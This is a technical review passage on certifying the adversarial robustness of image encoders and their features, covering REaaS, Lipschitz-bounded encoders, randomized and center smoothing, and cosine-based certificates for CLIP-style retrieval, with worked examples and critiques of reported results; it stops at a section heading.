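A provider's feature bound is an upper limit on how far the features can move if the input changes by at most r. A customer knows how far the features may move before its own classifier changes the label, and needs to find how large an input change is still safe. REaaS, a system designed by Qu and colleagues, converts the provider's feature bound into that safe input change.

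### Turning a feature radius into an input radius

An ordinary encoder service has a single function, which takes an image and returns its features. The client can't run bound propagation through an encoder it can't see, so its only option is smoothing, with one query for every noisy copy. REaaS adds a second function. Certifying a test image then takes three steps:

1. The client requests the features z = g(x).
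2. The client treats its own classifier h as a complete network with input z, and finds a radius R_F such that no change to z shorter than R_F alters the label. It can use any output certificate for this, including CROWN or smoothing with noise added to z.
3. The client sends x and R_F to the provider, which returns an input radius R. Any change to x shorter than R moves the features by less than R_F, so the label can't change.

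The client keeps its classifier private, and the provider keeps its weights private. Ideally, the provider would return

$$R = \max\, r \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < r} \lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 < R_F.$$

The inner maximum is too hard to compute for a deep encoder, so the provider replaces it with an upper bound. For each feature i, CROWN encloses gᵢ between two linear functions of the input. The lowest and highest values of these functions within distance r of x have simple formulas, and subtracting gᵢ(x) gives limits on how far the feature can move:

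$$L_i(r) \;\le\; g_i(x+\delta)-g_i(x) \;\le\; U_i(r).$$

The provider takes the worse of the two limits for each of the d features and combines them into one distance:

$$D(r) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\big(L_i(r)^2,\; U_i(r)^2\big)}.$$

It then uses bisection to search for the largest r with D(r) < R_F. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if it passes and the new upper end if it fails. With a precision of 0.001, the search takes 14 rounds, and the provider returns the lower end. Loose CROWN bounds make the radius smaller than it could be, but the result is still safe because the lower end only moves to a value that has passed the test.

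Consider the two-number encoder from earlier, g(x) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂), at x = (1, 0.2). Within an input distance r, the first feature can move by r in either direction and the second by 0.1r, so

$$D(r) = \sqrt{r^2 + 0.01r^2} \approx 1.005\,r.$$

Readout A, which outputs yes when the first feature exceeds 0.5, has R_F = 0.5. The provider tries 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, all of which fail, and then 0.3125, which passes with D = 0.314. The search converges to 0.4975, slightly below the true distance of 0.5.

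### What the conversion loses

The bound is much looser for readout B, which outputs yes when the second feature is positive. B's decision boundary is 0.02 away in feature space, so the provider returns a radius of about 0.02, although the true input distance is 0.2. Because the client sent only the distance and not the direction, the provider must allow for movement along the first feature, which B ignores, as well as along the second, which the encoder shrinks tenfold.

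Bounding each feature separately and then combining the limits can also overestimate how far the features move together. Suppose an encoder rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. Each feature can move by r, so D(r) = √2·r, but an input change of size r moves the pair by exactly r, because the two features cannot both reach their limits under the same change. With 256 features, the same effect could inflate the bound by a factor of up to √256, or 16. This can happen even when the limit on each feature is exact, as Qu and colleagues prove CROWN's limits are for an encoder with one linear layer. For such an encoder, the spectral norm gives the exact maximum displacement, so a provider could compute both bounds and use the smaller.

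The losses were modest in their experiments. Average certified radii under REaaS were 10% to 12% smaller with CROWN, and 5% to 9% smaller with smoothing, than those for a client who has the encoder's weights and can certify the whole network at once. CROWN's bounds on the encoder are loose for both clients, so the REaaS radii can still be far below the true distances.

### Results on small encoders

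Qu and colleagues pre-trained encoders without labels on Tiny-ImageNet or STL10, two collections of small photographs, with every image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Each encoder had about 550,000 parameters, in four convolutional layers and one dense layer that output 256 features. The clients' classifiers had two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

The table gives the average certified radius in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, for the encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. RoCL is a form of adversarial training in which PGD alters images and the encoder learns to give the altered and original versions similar features.

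| Encoder | Method of certification | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Noise on the image, no conversion | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary | REaaS, noise on the features | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | REaaS, noise on the features | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | REaaS, noise on the features | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | REaaS, CROWN | 0.138 | 0.258 | 0.090 |

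A radius of 0.275 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 70 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about 1.3 levels each. The usual maximum-norm limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 levels per value.

The fair comparison is between the first and fourth rows, which show the best a client could do with each kind of service. On SVHN, REaaS with the specially trained encoder raises the average radius from 0.226 to 0.275, about a fifth. It needs 2 queries per test image instead of 100,000, and about 1 second of server time instead of 73. It also needs 1 query per training image instead of 25, because the client can add fresh noise to stored features in each round of training. A client of the ordinary service could make fewer queries by using fewer noisy copies, but with 1,000 copies the radius on SVHN falls to 0.186.

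Encoders pre-trained on STL10 gave similar results, with a radius of 0.278 on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose 200 classes leave much smaller margins, the radius was only 0.033.

Enlarging client images increases the certified radius but leaves the certified change per pixel about the same. When Qu and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels, the average radius with smoothing rose from 0.153 to 0.305. The radius grows because the provider shrinks these images back to 32 by 32 before encoding them, and averaging each block of four pixels at least halves the Euclidean length of a change. But the larger image has four times as many pixels, so the same brightness change at every pixel has twice the Euclidean length, which offsets the larger radius.

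The method extends to text if the input radius is the number of replaced words. With an encoder for film reviews, clients could certify robustness to an average of about 2.5 synonym replacements.

The second function might also help someone steal the encoder. Qu and colleagues trained copies of the encoder from the service's answers, then built CIFAR-10 classifiers on the copies. Accuracy was 62.3% using the first function alone and at most 63.4% using both functions and twice as many queries.

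### Why ordinary encoders get almost no radius

The certified radius can be close to zero because the features move a lot, because the bound overstates their movement, or for both reasons. The table suggests that the bound is a large part of the problem. On SVHN, the ordinary encoder had a certified radius of 0.226 with noise added to the image, but 0.011 when the certificate relied on CROWN's bounds for the encoder. The comparison is inexact because smoothing over images changes the classifier and can hide abrupt movements in the features. An attack on the same encoder's features would help separate the two causes by showing how far the features can be made to move.

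The bounds get looser from layer to layer. Wherever the attacker can change a neuron's sign, the gap between CROWN's two lines widens the ranges in the next layer, which leaves the signs of more neurons there undetermined. Ordinary training does nothing to keep these ranges narrow.

Adversarial training with RoCL reduces the movements that PGD finds but can still leave the layer bounds very large. In the terms of Brau and colleagues, such an encoder is robust but not certifiable. The pattern was the same for pre-training with labels, where the radius on SVHN was 0.011 for an ordinary encoder, 0.021 after adversarial training and 0.292 with the spectral-norm penalty.

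### The spectral-norm penalty

The penalty targets the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how far the features can move. Qu and colleagues add this product to the average pre-training loss ℓ over a batch of m images:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(i) \;+\; \lambda\prod_{j=1}^{n}\lVert T_j\rVert_s.$$

Here ‖Tⱼ‖ₛ is the spectral norm of the jth of n linear layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qu and colleagues estimate the norms with ten steps of the power method. This method tends to underestimate them, but that is harmless because the estimates are used only in training, and CROWN computes the certificate.

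An encoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features. If every feature became ten times smaller, the product and the client's R_F would both become ten times smaller, and the input radius would stay the same. The rise from 0.011 to 0.275 therefore requires the worst-case movement to shrink relative to the distances between classes. Smaller weights probably also leave fewer neurons undecided, which tightens CROWN's bounds.

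Increasing λ lowers accuracy on clean images but makes certified accuracy decline more slowly as the perturbation grows. The average certified radius first rises with λ and then falls, because an encoder with too strong a penalty no longer separates the classes well. The default, λ = 0.00075, is a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness. A provider has to choose one λ for all its clients, including those who don't need a certificate and would prefer higher clean accuracy.

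### A feature map simple enough to bound by hand

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) also divides a feature-space radius by a bound on the feature map, but keeps the map very simple. The method is for attacks that go in one direction. For example, spammers disguise spam as ordinary mail, but nobody does the reverse, so only the answer "spam" needs a certificate.

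Their classifier applies a feature map g and then a score s, and answers "spam" when s(g(x)) is positive. The score is a convex function, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. A neural network with ReLUs is convex if all its weights after the first layer are zero or positive. If the features move from z to z′, then

$$s(z') \;\ge\; s(z) + \nabla s(z)\cdot(z'-z) \;\ge\; s(z) - \lVert\nabla s(z)\rVert_2\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_2.$$

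The score therefore stays positive while the features move less than s(z)/‖∇s(z)‖₂. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant K of the feature map gives the input radius

$$R = \frac{s(g(x))}{K\,\lVert\nabla s(g(x))\rVert_2}.$$

For an ordinary network, the gradient at one point isn't enough to guarantee the answer, because the score could drop steeply just beyond that point. A convex score can't fall below its tangent plane, but it can rise far above it, so the formula can't certify the answer "not spam".

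The bound on the feature map is proved. For pictures of cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues use g(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour. Each half changes by no more than the input does, so K is at most √2. For some other tasks they use no feature map, so K = 1. The bound is easy to prove because the map contains nothing learned apart from an average, but for the same reason the map would be of little use to someone building classifiers for other tasks.

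A certificate for a cat or dog picture takes about 0.002 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for smoothing and 9.1 for α,β-CROWN. The formula also works in other norms, such as the sum of absolute changes. In one test with that norm, each pixel represents a byte of a program file, and a certified radius of r means that no attacker can hide malware by rewriting r bytes. An attacker who reorders unrelated instructions may change many more than r bytes.

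Restricting the scores to be convex lowers accuracy. Without the feature map, the cat and dog classifier fits only 73.4% of its training images. Pfrommer and colleagues show that some convex network fits them all, but nobody had found a way to train such a network.

### A similarity metric with a constant of 1

A learned encoder can also have a proved bound if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses such an encoder to measure how similar two images look, defining the distance between them as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. People have a reason to attack such metrics because they help to find copied images and filter known ones.

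The leading metric at the time, DreamSim, combined the features of three transformers. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. DreamSim's choices matched people's 96.2% of the time. When an attacker could change the reference by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, and at 2.0 it fell to 0.9%.

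LipSim could not bound DreamSim's transformers, so it trained a replacement network to imitate their features. The replacement has 20 convolutional and 7 dense layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any choice of weights. Cosine similarity requires dividing features by their length, which can greatly increase the distance between two short vectors. LipSim instead shifts the features to make them longer and projects them onto the ball of radius 1, which never increases distances. The projection gives any vector of length at least 1 a length of exactly 1. LipSim gives no output for shorter vectors, but none occurred on NIGHT.

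Changing one image by δ can therefore change its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂. For a choice between pictures x₀ and x₁, the difference between their distances from the reference x is

$$d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1) = g(x)\cdot\big(g(x_1)-g(x_0)\big).$$

This is a linear readout whose weights come from the other two pictures. The choice can't change while the reference moves less than

$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)|}{\lVert g(x_0)-g(x_1)\rVert_2}.$$

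Two nearly identical candidates have a small difference in distance, but the denominator is small too, so the certificate can still be useful.

The table shows how well two versions of LipSim agree with people. The second version uses a training loss that requires a larger difference between the two distances.

| Required difference in training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
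|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Even with a proved Lipschitz constant of 1, certified robustness can be far lower than the robustness measured under attack. A version of LipSim with the same clean score as the first row kept 82.9% agreement under attack with a budget of 0.5, whereas the certified agreement is 11.2% at a smaller budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). The features near a typical image probably move much less than the constant allows.

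### Normal distributions in a pre-trained feature space

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, start with a much larger encoder. They take the version of CLIP that FARE hardened at 4/255, freeze it, and train a few layers on top so that each class's features roughly follow a normal distribution. The classifier then fits a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which describes the spread and shape of the cloud, to the features of each class k. It picks the class with the highest score

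$$-(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \log\det\Sigma_k + 2\log\pi_k,$$

where πₖ is the share of images in class k. The first term measures how far the features are from the centre of the class relative to its spread.

Because the scores are quadratic, the classifier has an explicit feature-space radius. Let m be the margin, and let c be the largest value, over the rival classes i, of

$$\lVert \Sigma_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y)-\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)\rVert_2,$$

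where y is the winning class. Moving the features by a distance t reduces the winner's lead by at most 2ct + at². The number a accounts for differences in the shapes of the classes and is zero if they all have the same shape. The label is safe for any movement shorter than

$$R_F = \frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+a\,m}}.$$

Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, with means 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. At z = 1, the squared distances are 1 and 9, so m = 8 and c = 4, and the radius is 8/8 = 1. This is exactly the distance to the boundary at 2.

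The proof of the feature-space radius applies to the fitted classifier even if the features aren't normally distributed. The normal distribution matters for predicting how many images can be certified. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between the true distribution and the fitted one is κ, certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower than under the fitted distribution. A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

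The radius in input space is only an estimate, because it is R_F divided by a local Lipschitz constant for the encoder that Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with CLEVER. This method samples gradients near the image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient norm. If the samples miss a spot where the encoder is steeper, the reported radius is too large. The theorem's formula also differs from the one in its proof. The proof multiplies the whole denominator by the Lipschitz constant, while the theorem multiplies only the square root in the denominator, which overstates the radius if the constant exceeds 1.

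The reported accuracies are high. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 90.1%, and "certified" accuracy is 78.2% at radius 0.5 and 40.5% at radius 1. On ImageNet, "certified" accuracy at radius 1 is 45.7%, and each image takes 2.7 minutes, slightly less than with smoothing. Without a proved bound on the encoder, however, the "certified" accuracies are estimates of robustness and should not be ranked with certificates.

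### Encoders of present size

No method described so far proves a useful layer-by-layer bound for an existing encoder such as CLIP. The large CLIP encoder that many vision-language models use has about 300 million parameters, more than 500 times as many as the encoder in REaaS.

Computation is one obstacle. Qu and colleagues report that the computation in each bisection round is proportional to the square of the number of layers times the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer. That layer has about 16,000 neurons in their encoder and about a million in CLIP when it processes a 224 by 224 image. If this scaling holds, a computation that takes one second on their encoder would take about three days per image on CLIP, even before accounting for CLIP's greater depth. A better implementation could reduce the time considerably, but the bounds would also have to stay tight through 24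 transformer blocks. Even on the tiny transformers in the 2026 verification competition, the winner left more than a third of the instances unsolved.

Multiplying layer constants takes little compute for a network of any size, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so this kind of guarantee requires replacing it. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces it with a version of ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that moves features between neighbouring positions. Menon and colleagues still call tight bounds for transformers a significant challenge, and they found that training for large margins restricts the weights in successive layers.

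LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems of its kind had at most 32 million, so size alone no longer prevents this kind of certification. Hu and colleagues certified the labels, but the same construction also certifies the features. If every layer before the readout has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the features can't move further than the input. A provider could offer this bound for every image without running CROWN or a search, and a client could use its own R_F directly as the input radius.

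It is less clear whether such features would be good enough for many tasks. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet, yet its clean accuracy there is about 18 points lower than the original CLIP's. Replacing DreamSim with LipSim also reduced agreement with human judgments by about ten points. A provider who wants to keep an existing transformer needs a method that doesn't depend on its layers. Xia and colleagues use such a method to obtain feature guarantees for CLIP, averaging its features over noisy copies of the image.

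## Certifying a feature map by averaging over random noise

The majority vote in randomized smoothing works for labels but not for feature vectors, because two noisy copies of an input almost never produce exactly the same vector. Researchers have instead used the centre or the mean of the noisy features.

### From votes to vectors

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The outputs can be feature vectors, pictures or anything else with a distance between them. Suppose a ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every input within the attack budget. For an attacked input, the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs then has a radius of at most R. Since the first ball contains more than half of the attacked input's outputs and the second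 contains at least half, the two balls overlap and their centres are at most 2R apart.

By the Gaussian smoothing theorem, R must be large enough that the ball holds more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs before a change of length ε if it is to hold more than half of them after the change. This share is 84% when ε = σ. The exact centre is hard to compute, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3R. For cosine distance, which satisfies only a relaxed version of the triangle inequality, the factor becomes 10. They certified a face detector for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, typically guaranteeing that the boxes on the clean and attacked pictures overlap by at least 80%. Each certificate in their experiments took one to three minutes.

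Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, use the mean instead. If every output of the encoder g has length 1, the averaged encoder

$$\hat g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

satisfies

$$\lVert \hat g(x+\delta) - \hat g(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma} \;\approx\; 0.8\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}.$$

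This guarantee applies to features, uses Euclidean distance, and holds for any encoder of any size. With noise of σ = 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 0.25, the averaged features move by at most 0.40. However, if noise scatters an encoder's features widely, the averages for different images become short and lie close together, so a movement of 0.40 may be enough to cross from one class to another.

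Pautov and colleagues apply the bound to classifiers that learn a new class from a few examples. Each class has a prototype, the average feature vector of its examples, and an image receives the class of the nearest prototype. If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival, the distance from the averaged features to the boundary between them is

$$t = \frac{\lVert c_2-\hat g(x)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert c_1-\hat g(x)\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert_2}.$$

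(The published theorem squares the norm in the denominator, but its derivation gives this form.) Dividing t by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified input radius of about 1.25σt. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses the same approach to certify which picture in a collection is the nearest match.

Pautov and colleagues compute t only for the second-nearest prototype, which isn't always safe. Suppose the averaged feature is the number 0 and the prototypes are at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The boundary between the two nearest prototypes is at 0.525, but the one between 0.5 and −0.6 is at −0.05, more than ten times closer to the feature. A valid certificate has to use the smallest t over all the other prototypes.

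Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, improve the radius for prototypes of length 1 to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

At t = 0.8, this is 1.28σ instead of 1.00σ, but the two formulas almost agree for small t. Korzh and colleagues also check only the two nearest prototypes, so their radius needs the same correction.

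### A bound on the cosine

Xia and colleagues use the same averaged encoder but measure how closely its features for an attacked image match the original encoder's features for the clean image. This suits a readout that someone built for the original encoder. Their bound depends on how stable the encoder is under noise at the image in question, which they measure with the Gaussian robustness score

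$$S(x) = \frac12\Big(1+\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(g(x+\eta),\,g(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

If noise leaves the features unchanged, S is 1. If the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.8 with the clean ones, S is 0.9. For every change δ of length at most ε, the theorem guarantees

$$\cos\big(\hat g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

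provided that Φ⁻¹(S(x)) exceeds ε/σ, which makes the right-hand side positive.

The proof keeps the clean image x fixed and follows the similarity to g(x) as the input changes.

1. For any input u, let s(u) = (1 + g(u)·g(x))/2. Both vectors have length 1, so s(u) lies between 0 and 1.
2. Average s over noise around u. Since the inner product is linear, the result is Sₓ(u) = (1 + ĝ(u)·g(x))/2. At u = x, it equals S(x).
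3. Apply the Gaussian smoothing theorem, which holds for any score between 0 and 1 as well as for votes. Since Φ⁻¹(Sₓ(u)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, Sₓ(x + δ) is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ).
4. Double both sides and subtract 1. The left-hand side becomes ĝ(x + δ)·g(x), and the right-hand side becomes the bound in the theorem.
5. Divide the inner product by the length of ĝ(x + δ) to get the cosine. An average of vectors of length 1 is at most 1 long, so the division can't reduce a positive inner product.

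The theorem extends from votes to scores because the worst case is the same. Among all scores with a given average, the one whose average falls fastest is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, like the worst-case classifier in the proof for labels.

If S = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and the budget is 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 0.78. Since Φ(0.78) is about 0.78, the cosine is at least about 0.57. For the same values, the Lipschitz bound of Pautov and colleagues guarantees an inner product of only 0.8 − 0.40 = 0.40.

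We can also solve for the largest change that keeps the cosine above a chosen value c:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\right).$$

Xia and colleagues usually report this radius for c = 0.5, which allows the features to turn by up to 60 degrees. In the example, the radius is 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.67), or about 0.30.

### Adding a denoiser and a mapper

Few pre-trained encoders produce stable features under heavy noise, and retraining one would require realigning every model that uses its features. Xia and colleagues freeze the encoder and train two small networks around it, together called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster.

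The denoiser, which has about 10 million parameters, processes each noisy copy before the encoder does. Its training loss penalizes differences between the denoised and clean images and differences in direction between their features. The mapper comes after the encoder and adds a correction to the features that depends on the noise level. Its training also rewards closeness to the clean features, and it penalizes changing the mean or spread of any feature or altering features when there is no noise. These penalties are meant to keep the features usable by existing readouts.

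The proof covers the whole system, as it does with a denoiser in front of a classifier, provided the system rescales the corrected features to a length of at most 1 before averaging. Neither network needs labels for training, and Xia and colleagues trained both on 5,000 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes.

### From a cosine to a retrieved caption

A retrieval system compares an image's features with those of many captions and returns the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Let z be the features of the clean image, t_y those of the returned caption and t_k those of another caption, all unit vectors. The two captions' scores are a_y = z·t_y and a_k = z·t_k, and the similarity between the captions is ρ = t_y·t_k.

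The captions tie for any image vector v with v·(t_y − t_k) = 0, which is a flat plane through the origin. The distance from z to this plane is

$$\frac{z\cdot(t_y-t_k)}{\lVert t_y-t_k\rVert_2} = \frac{a_y-a_k}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

Since z has length 1, this distance is also the sine of the angle between z and the plane. The largest cosine between z and any vector on the plane is therefore

$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

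If the cosine between the attacked features and z is above γₖ for every rival k, the features can't have crossed any boundary, so the retrieved caption stays the same. Setting c to the largest γₖ in the formula for R gives the certified radius for retrieval.

Suppose the winning caption scores 0.30, a rival scores 0.25 and the captions have a similarity of 0.8. Then

$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1-\frac{0.0025}{0.4}} \approx 0.997,$$

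which corresponds to an angle of only 4.5 degrees. A guaranteed cosine of 0.57 is far too low. S must exceed 0.998 for any certificate at all, and 0.9997 for a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5. The scores in this example are realistic. *Modest-Align* (2025) found that CLIP's scores for images and their own captions mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of about 0.30 on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

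Xia and colleagues also bound the similarity between the attacked features and a single target vector. If the clean similarity is a and the guaranteed cosine is c, the attacked similarity is at least

$$c\,a - \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)}.$$

With a = 0.30 and c = 0.57, this bound is −0.61, which is useless. At c = 0.997, it is 0.22, below the rival's clean score of 0.25. The caption still scores higher than the rival under that attack, because an attack that lowers the caption's score that much also lowers the score of a rival with similar features.

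Replacing the prototypes in the formula of Korzh and colleagues with captions of length 1 gives a retrieval certificate more directly. If the scores are still 0.30 and 0.25 after averaging, then t is 0.079 and the radius with σ = 0.5 is about 0.05, without any condition on S. In practice, averaging would probably narrow the gap between the scores and reduce the radius. Computing the radius requires only the averaged features and the captions, so a provider could still send one vector for clients to use with their own captions. The cosine method gives a larger radius only if S exceeds about 0.9989.

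### Reported radii

Xia and colleagues tested the image–text encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. The table gives average certified radii in the Euclidean norm with σ = 0.5. All columns except the first show results with the denoiser and mapper.

| Encoder | Cosine above 0.5, encoder alone | Cosine above 0.5 | ImageNet label | ImageNet label, ordinary smoothing | COCO caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
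| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.035 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 0.103 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.91 | 0.83 | not reported |

The denoiser and mapper improve stability under noise. For CLIP, they raise the average radius for the features from 0.101 to 0.455. A change of 0.455 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture alters each colour value by only about 0.3 brightness levels.

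For retrieval, the average radius ranges from 0.035 to 0.155, depending on the encoder, the noise level and whether the test counts the top caption or the top five. With CLIP and the top caption, the average radius rises from 0.068 at σ = 0.125 to 0.100 at σ = 0.25, then falls to 0.035 at σ = 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the low figures to the many similar captions in COCO, which leave small margins.

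Some of the retrieval figures are hard to reconcile with the others. At σ = 0.25, Xia and colleagues report certified retrieval at radius 0.5 for 9.3% of COCO pictures with CLIP. With scores in CLIP's usual range, the required cosine is well above 0.5, so these pictures would also need a feature radius above 0.5. On ImageNet, 0.0% of pictures had a feature radius that large at the same noise level. Both figures can be right only if COCO pictures are far more stable under noise than ImageNet pictures.

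### Is a cosine of 0.5 high?

CLIP's features occupy a narrow cone, so the cosine between unrelated pictures is typically well above zero. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared every pair among 5,000 COCO pictures using CLIP's vision transformer and found an average cosine of 0.47 and a minimum of 0.05. A certified cosine of 0.5 therefore guarantees only slightly more similarity between the attacked and original features than is typical of unrelated pictures, and many unrelated pairs probably exceed 0.5.

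The baseline depends on the model and the measurement. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 among COCO images and among captions. Anyone setting a cosine threshold should first measure the baseline for their encoder.

The cone also inflates S. Even if noise made every picture as different from its original as an unrelated picture is, the average cosine would be 0.47 and S about 0.74. For comparison, a picture with CLIP's average radius of 0.101 has an average cosine of about 0.62 under noise.

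A provider could subtract the average feature vector before computing cosines, as Pulfer and colleagues did in their attacks. The theorem would still apply if the provider rescaled the centred features to length 1, because it assumes nothing else about the encoder. A cosine of 0.5 would then be more informative, but the certified radii would probably be smaller.

### The vector behind the ImageNet result

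The average radii for ImageNet labels are larger than those for the features and nearly match those from ordinary smoothing. Xia and colleagues' explanation, that features can move a long way without crossing a class boundary, is true in general but can't account for these numbers.

The cosine threshold γₖ is never below zero, so with σ = 0.5, a label radius of 1.00 requires Φ⁻¹(S) to be at least 2, however wide the margins are. For a picture with such a score, the feature radius (within which the feature cosine stays above 0.5) is at least 0.5 × (2 − 0.67), or 0.66. Every picture certified at a label radius of 1.00 should therefore have a feature radius above 0.625. With CLIP, Xia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 50.0% at a label radius of 1.00, but only 9.2% of the test pictures had a feature radius of at least 0.625. The corresponding figures are 64.0% and 19.4% for SigLIP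 2, and 57.3% and 4.1% for EVA-CLIP.

The score in the ImageNet test must therefore come from averaging the prediction vector rather than the image features. A one-layer readout turns the features into this vector, which has length 1, and compares it with one learned prototype per class. The prediction vector can be much more stable than the features because the readout has learned to separate the classes.

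The result is valid, but it is in effect an output certificate, because a new readout would need its own score S and so a new calculation over noisy copies. Unsurprisingly, the method performs about as well as ordinary smoothing, and this comparison doesn't show that one feature bound can serve many classifiers. The COCO test, whose radii are much smaller, is better evidence on that point because it compares the image features with captions directly.

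The ImageNet test is also easier than full ImageNet because it uses 50 classes instead of 1,000, and the readout, denoiser and mapper were all trained on pictures from those classes. CLIP's clean accuracy in this test is 95.9%, so its certified accuracy is not comparable with LipNeXt's on all 1,000 classes.

### Sampling error

The theorem uses the exact value of S, but an evaluator can only estimate it. Xia et al. average over 10,000 noisy copies. They use a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing but appear to use the plain average for S. Pautov et al. and Korzh et al. correct for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded samples is likely to be from the true mean.

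For scores between 0 and 1, 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1%, the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.019.$$

This correction lowers an estimate of 0.9 to 0.881, and the radius in the earlier example falls modestly, from 0.30 to 0.25. For retrieval, the correction is too large. Even if every noisy copy had exactly the clean features, the corrected score would be only 0.981, while the caption example requires 0.998. Sharper inequalities for averages close to 1 could still certify retrieval, but they would need extremely stable features or many more samples. The direct route still gives a valid radius for a single rival, though it falls from 0.05 to about 0.026.

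The theorem also applies to the exact averaged encoder, but a deployed system averages a limited number of noisy copies. If the average cosine under noise is 0.8, the mean of 8 noisy feature vectors can typically be up to about 0.21 from the true average. In the caption example, the decision boundary is only 0.08 from the clean features, so sampling error alone could change the retrieved caption.

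### Attacks on the features and on the classifier

Xia and colleagues attacked the features with PGD and with APGD, its AutoAttack version, trying to minimize the cosine between the attacked and clean features. At a Euclidean budget of 8, the cosine for CLIP stayed above 0.5 for 79.8% of pictures under PGD, but for only 5.4% under APGD.

The certificate is conservative compared with the results of these attacks. At a budget of 2, the cosine stayed above 0.5 for 98.0% of pictures under APGD, whereas the certificate covers only 0.8% at a radius of 0.75. Part of the difference could be because the attacks missed the worst change.

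The same attacks are a poor test of the classifier. Under APGD at a budget of 16, only 0.6% of pictures had a feature cosine above 0.5, but the classifier with CLIP still labelled 86.2% correctly, compared with 86.8% at a budget of 0.5. A change of 16 can move every value in a 224 by 224 picture by about 10 brightness levels, so accuracy probably stayed flat more because of the attack's objective than because the classifier is robust.

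In the two-number example, the change that moves the features furthest leaves readout B's answer unchanged, but another change of the same size flips it. A proper test would attack the classifier's own loss and average the gradient over many noisy copies.

### Language models that read the averaged features

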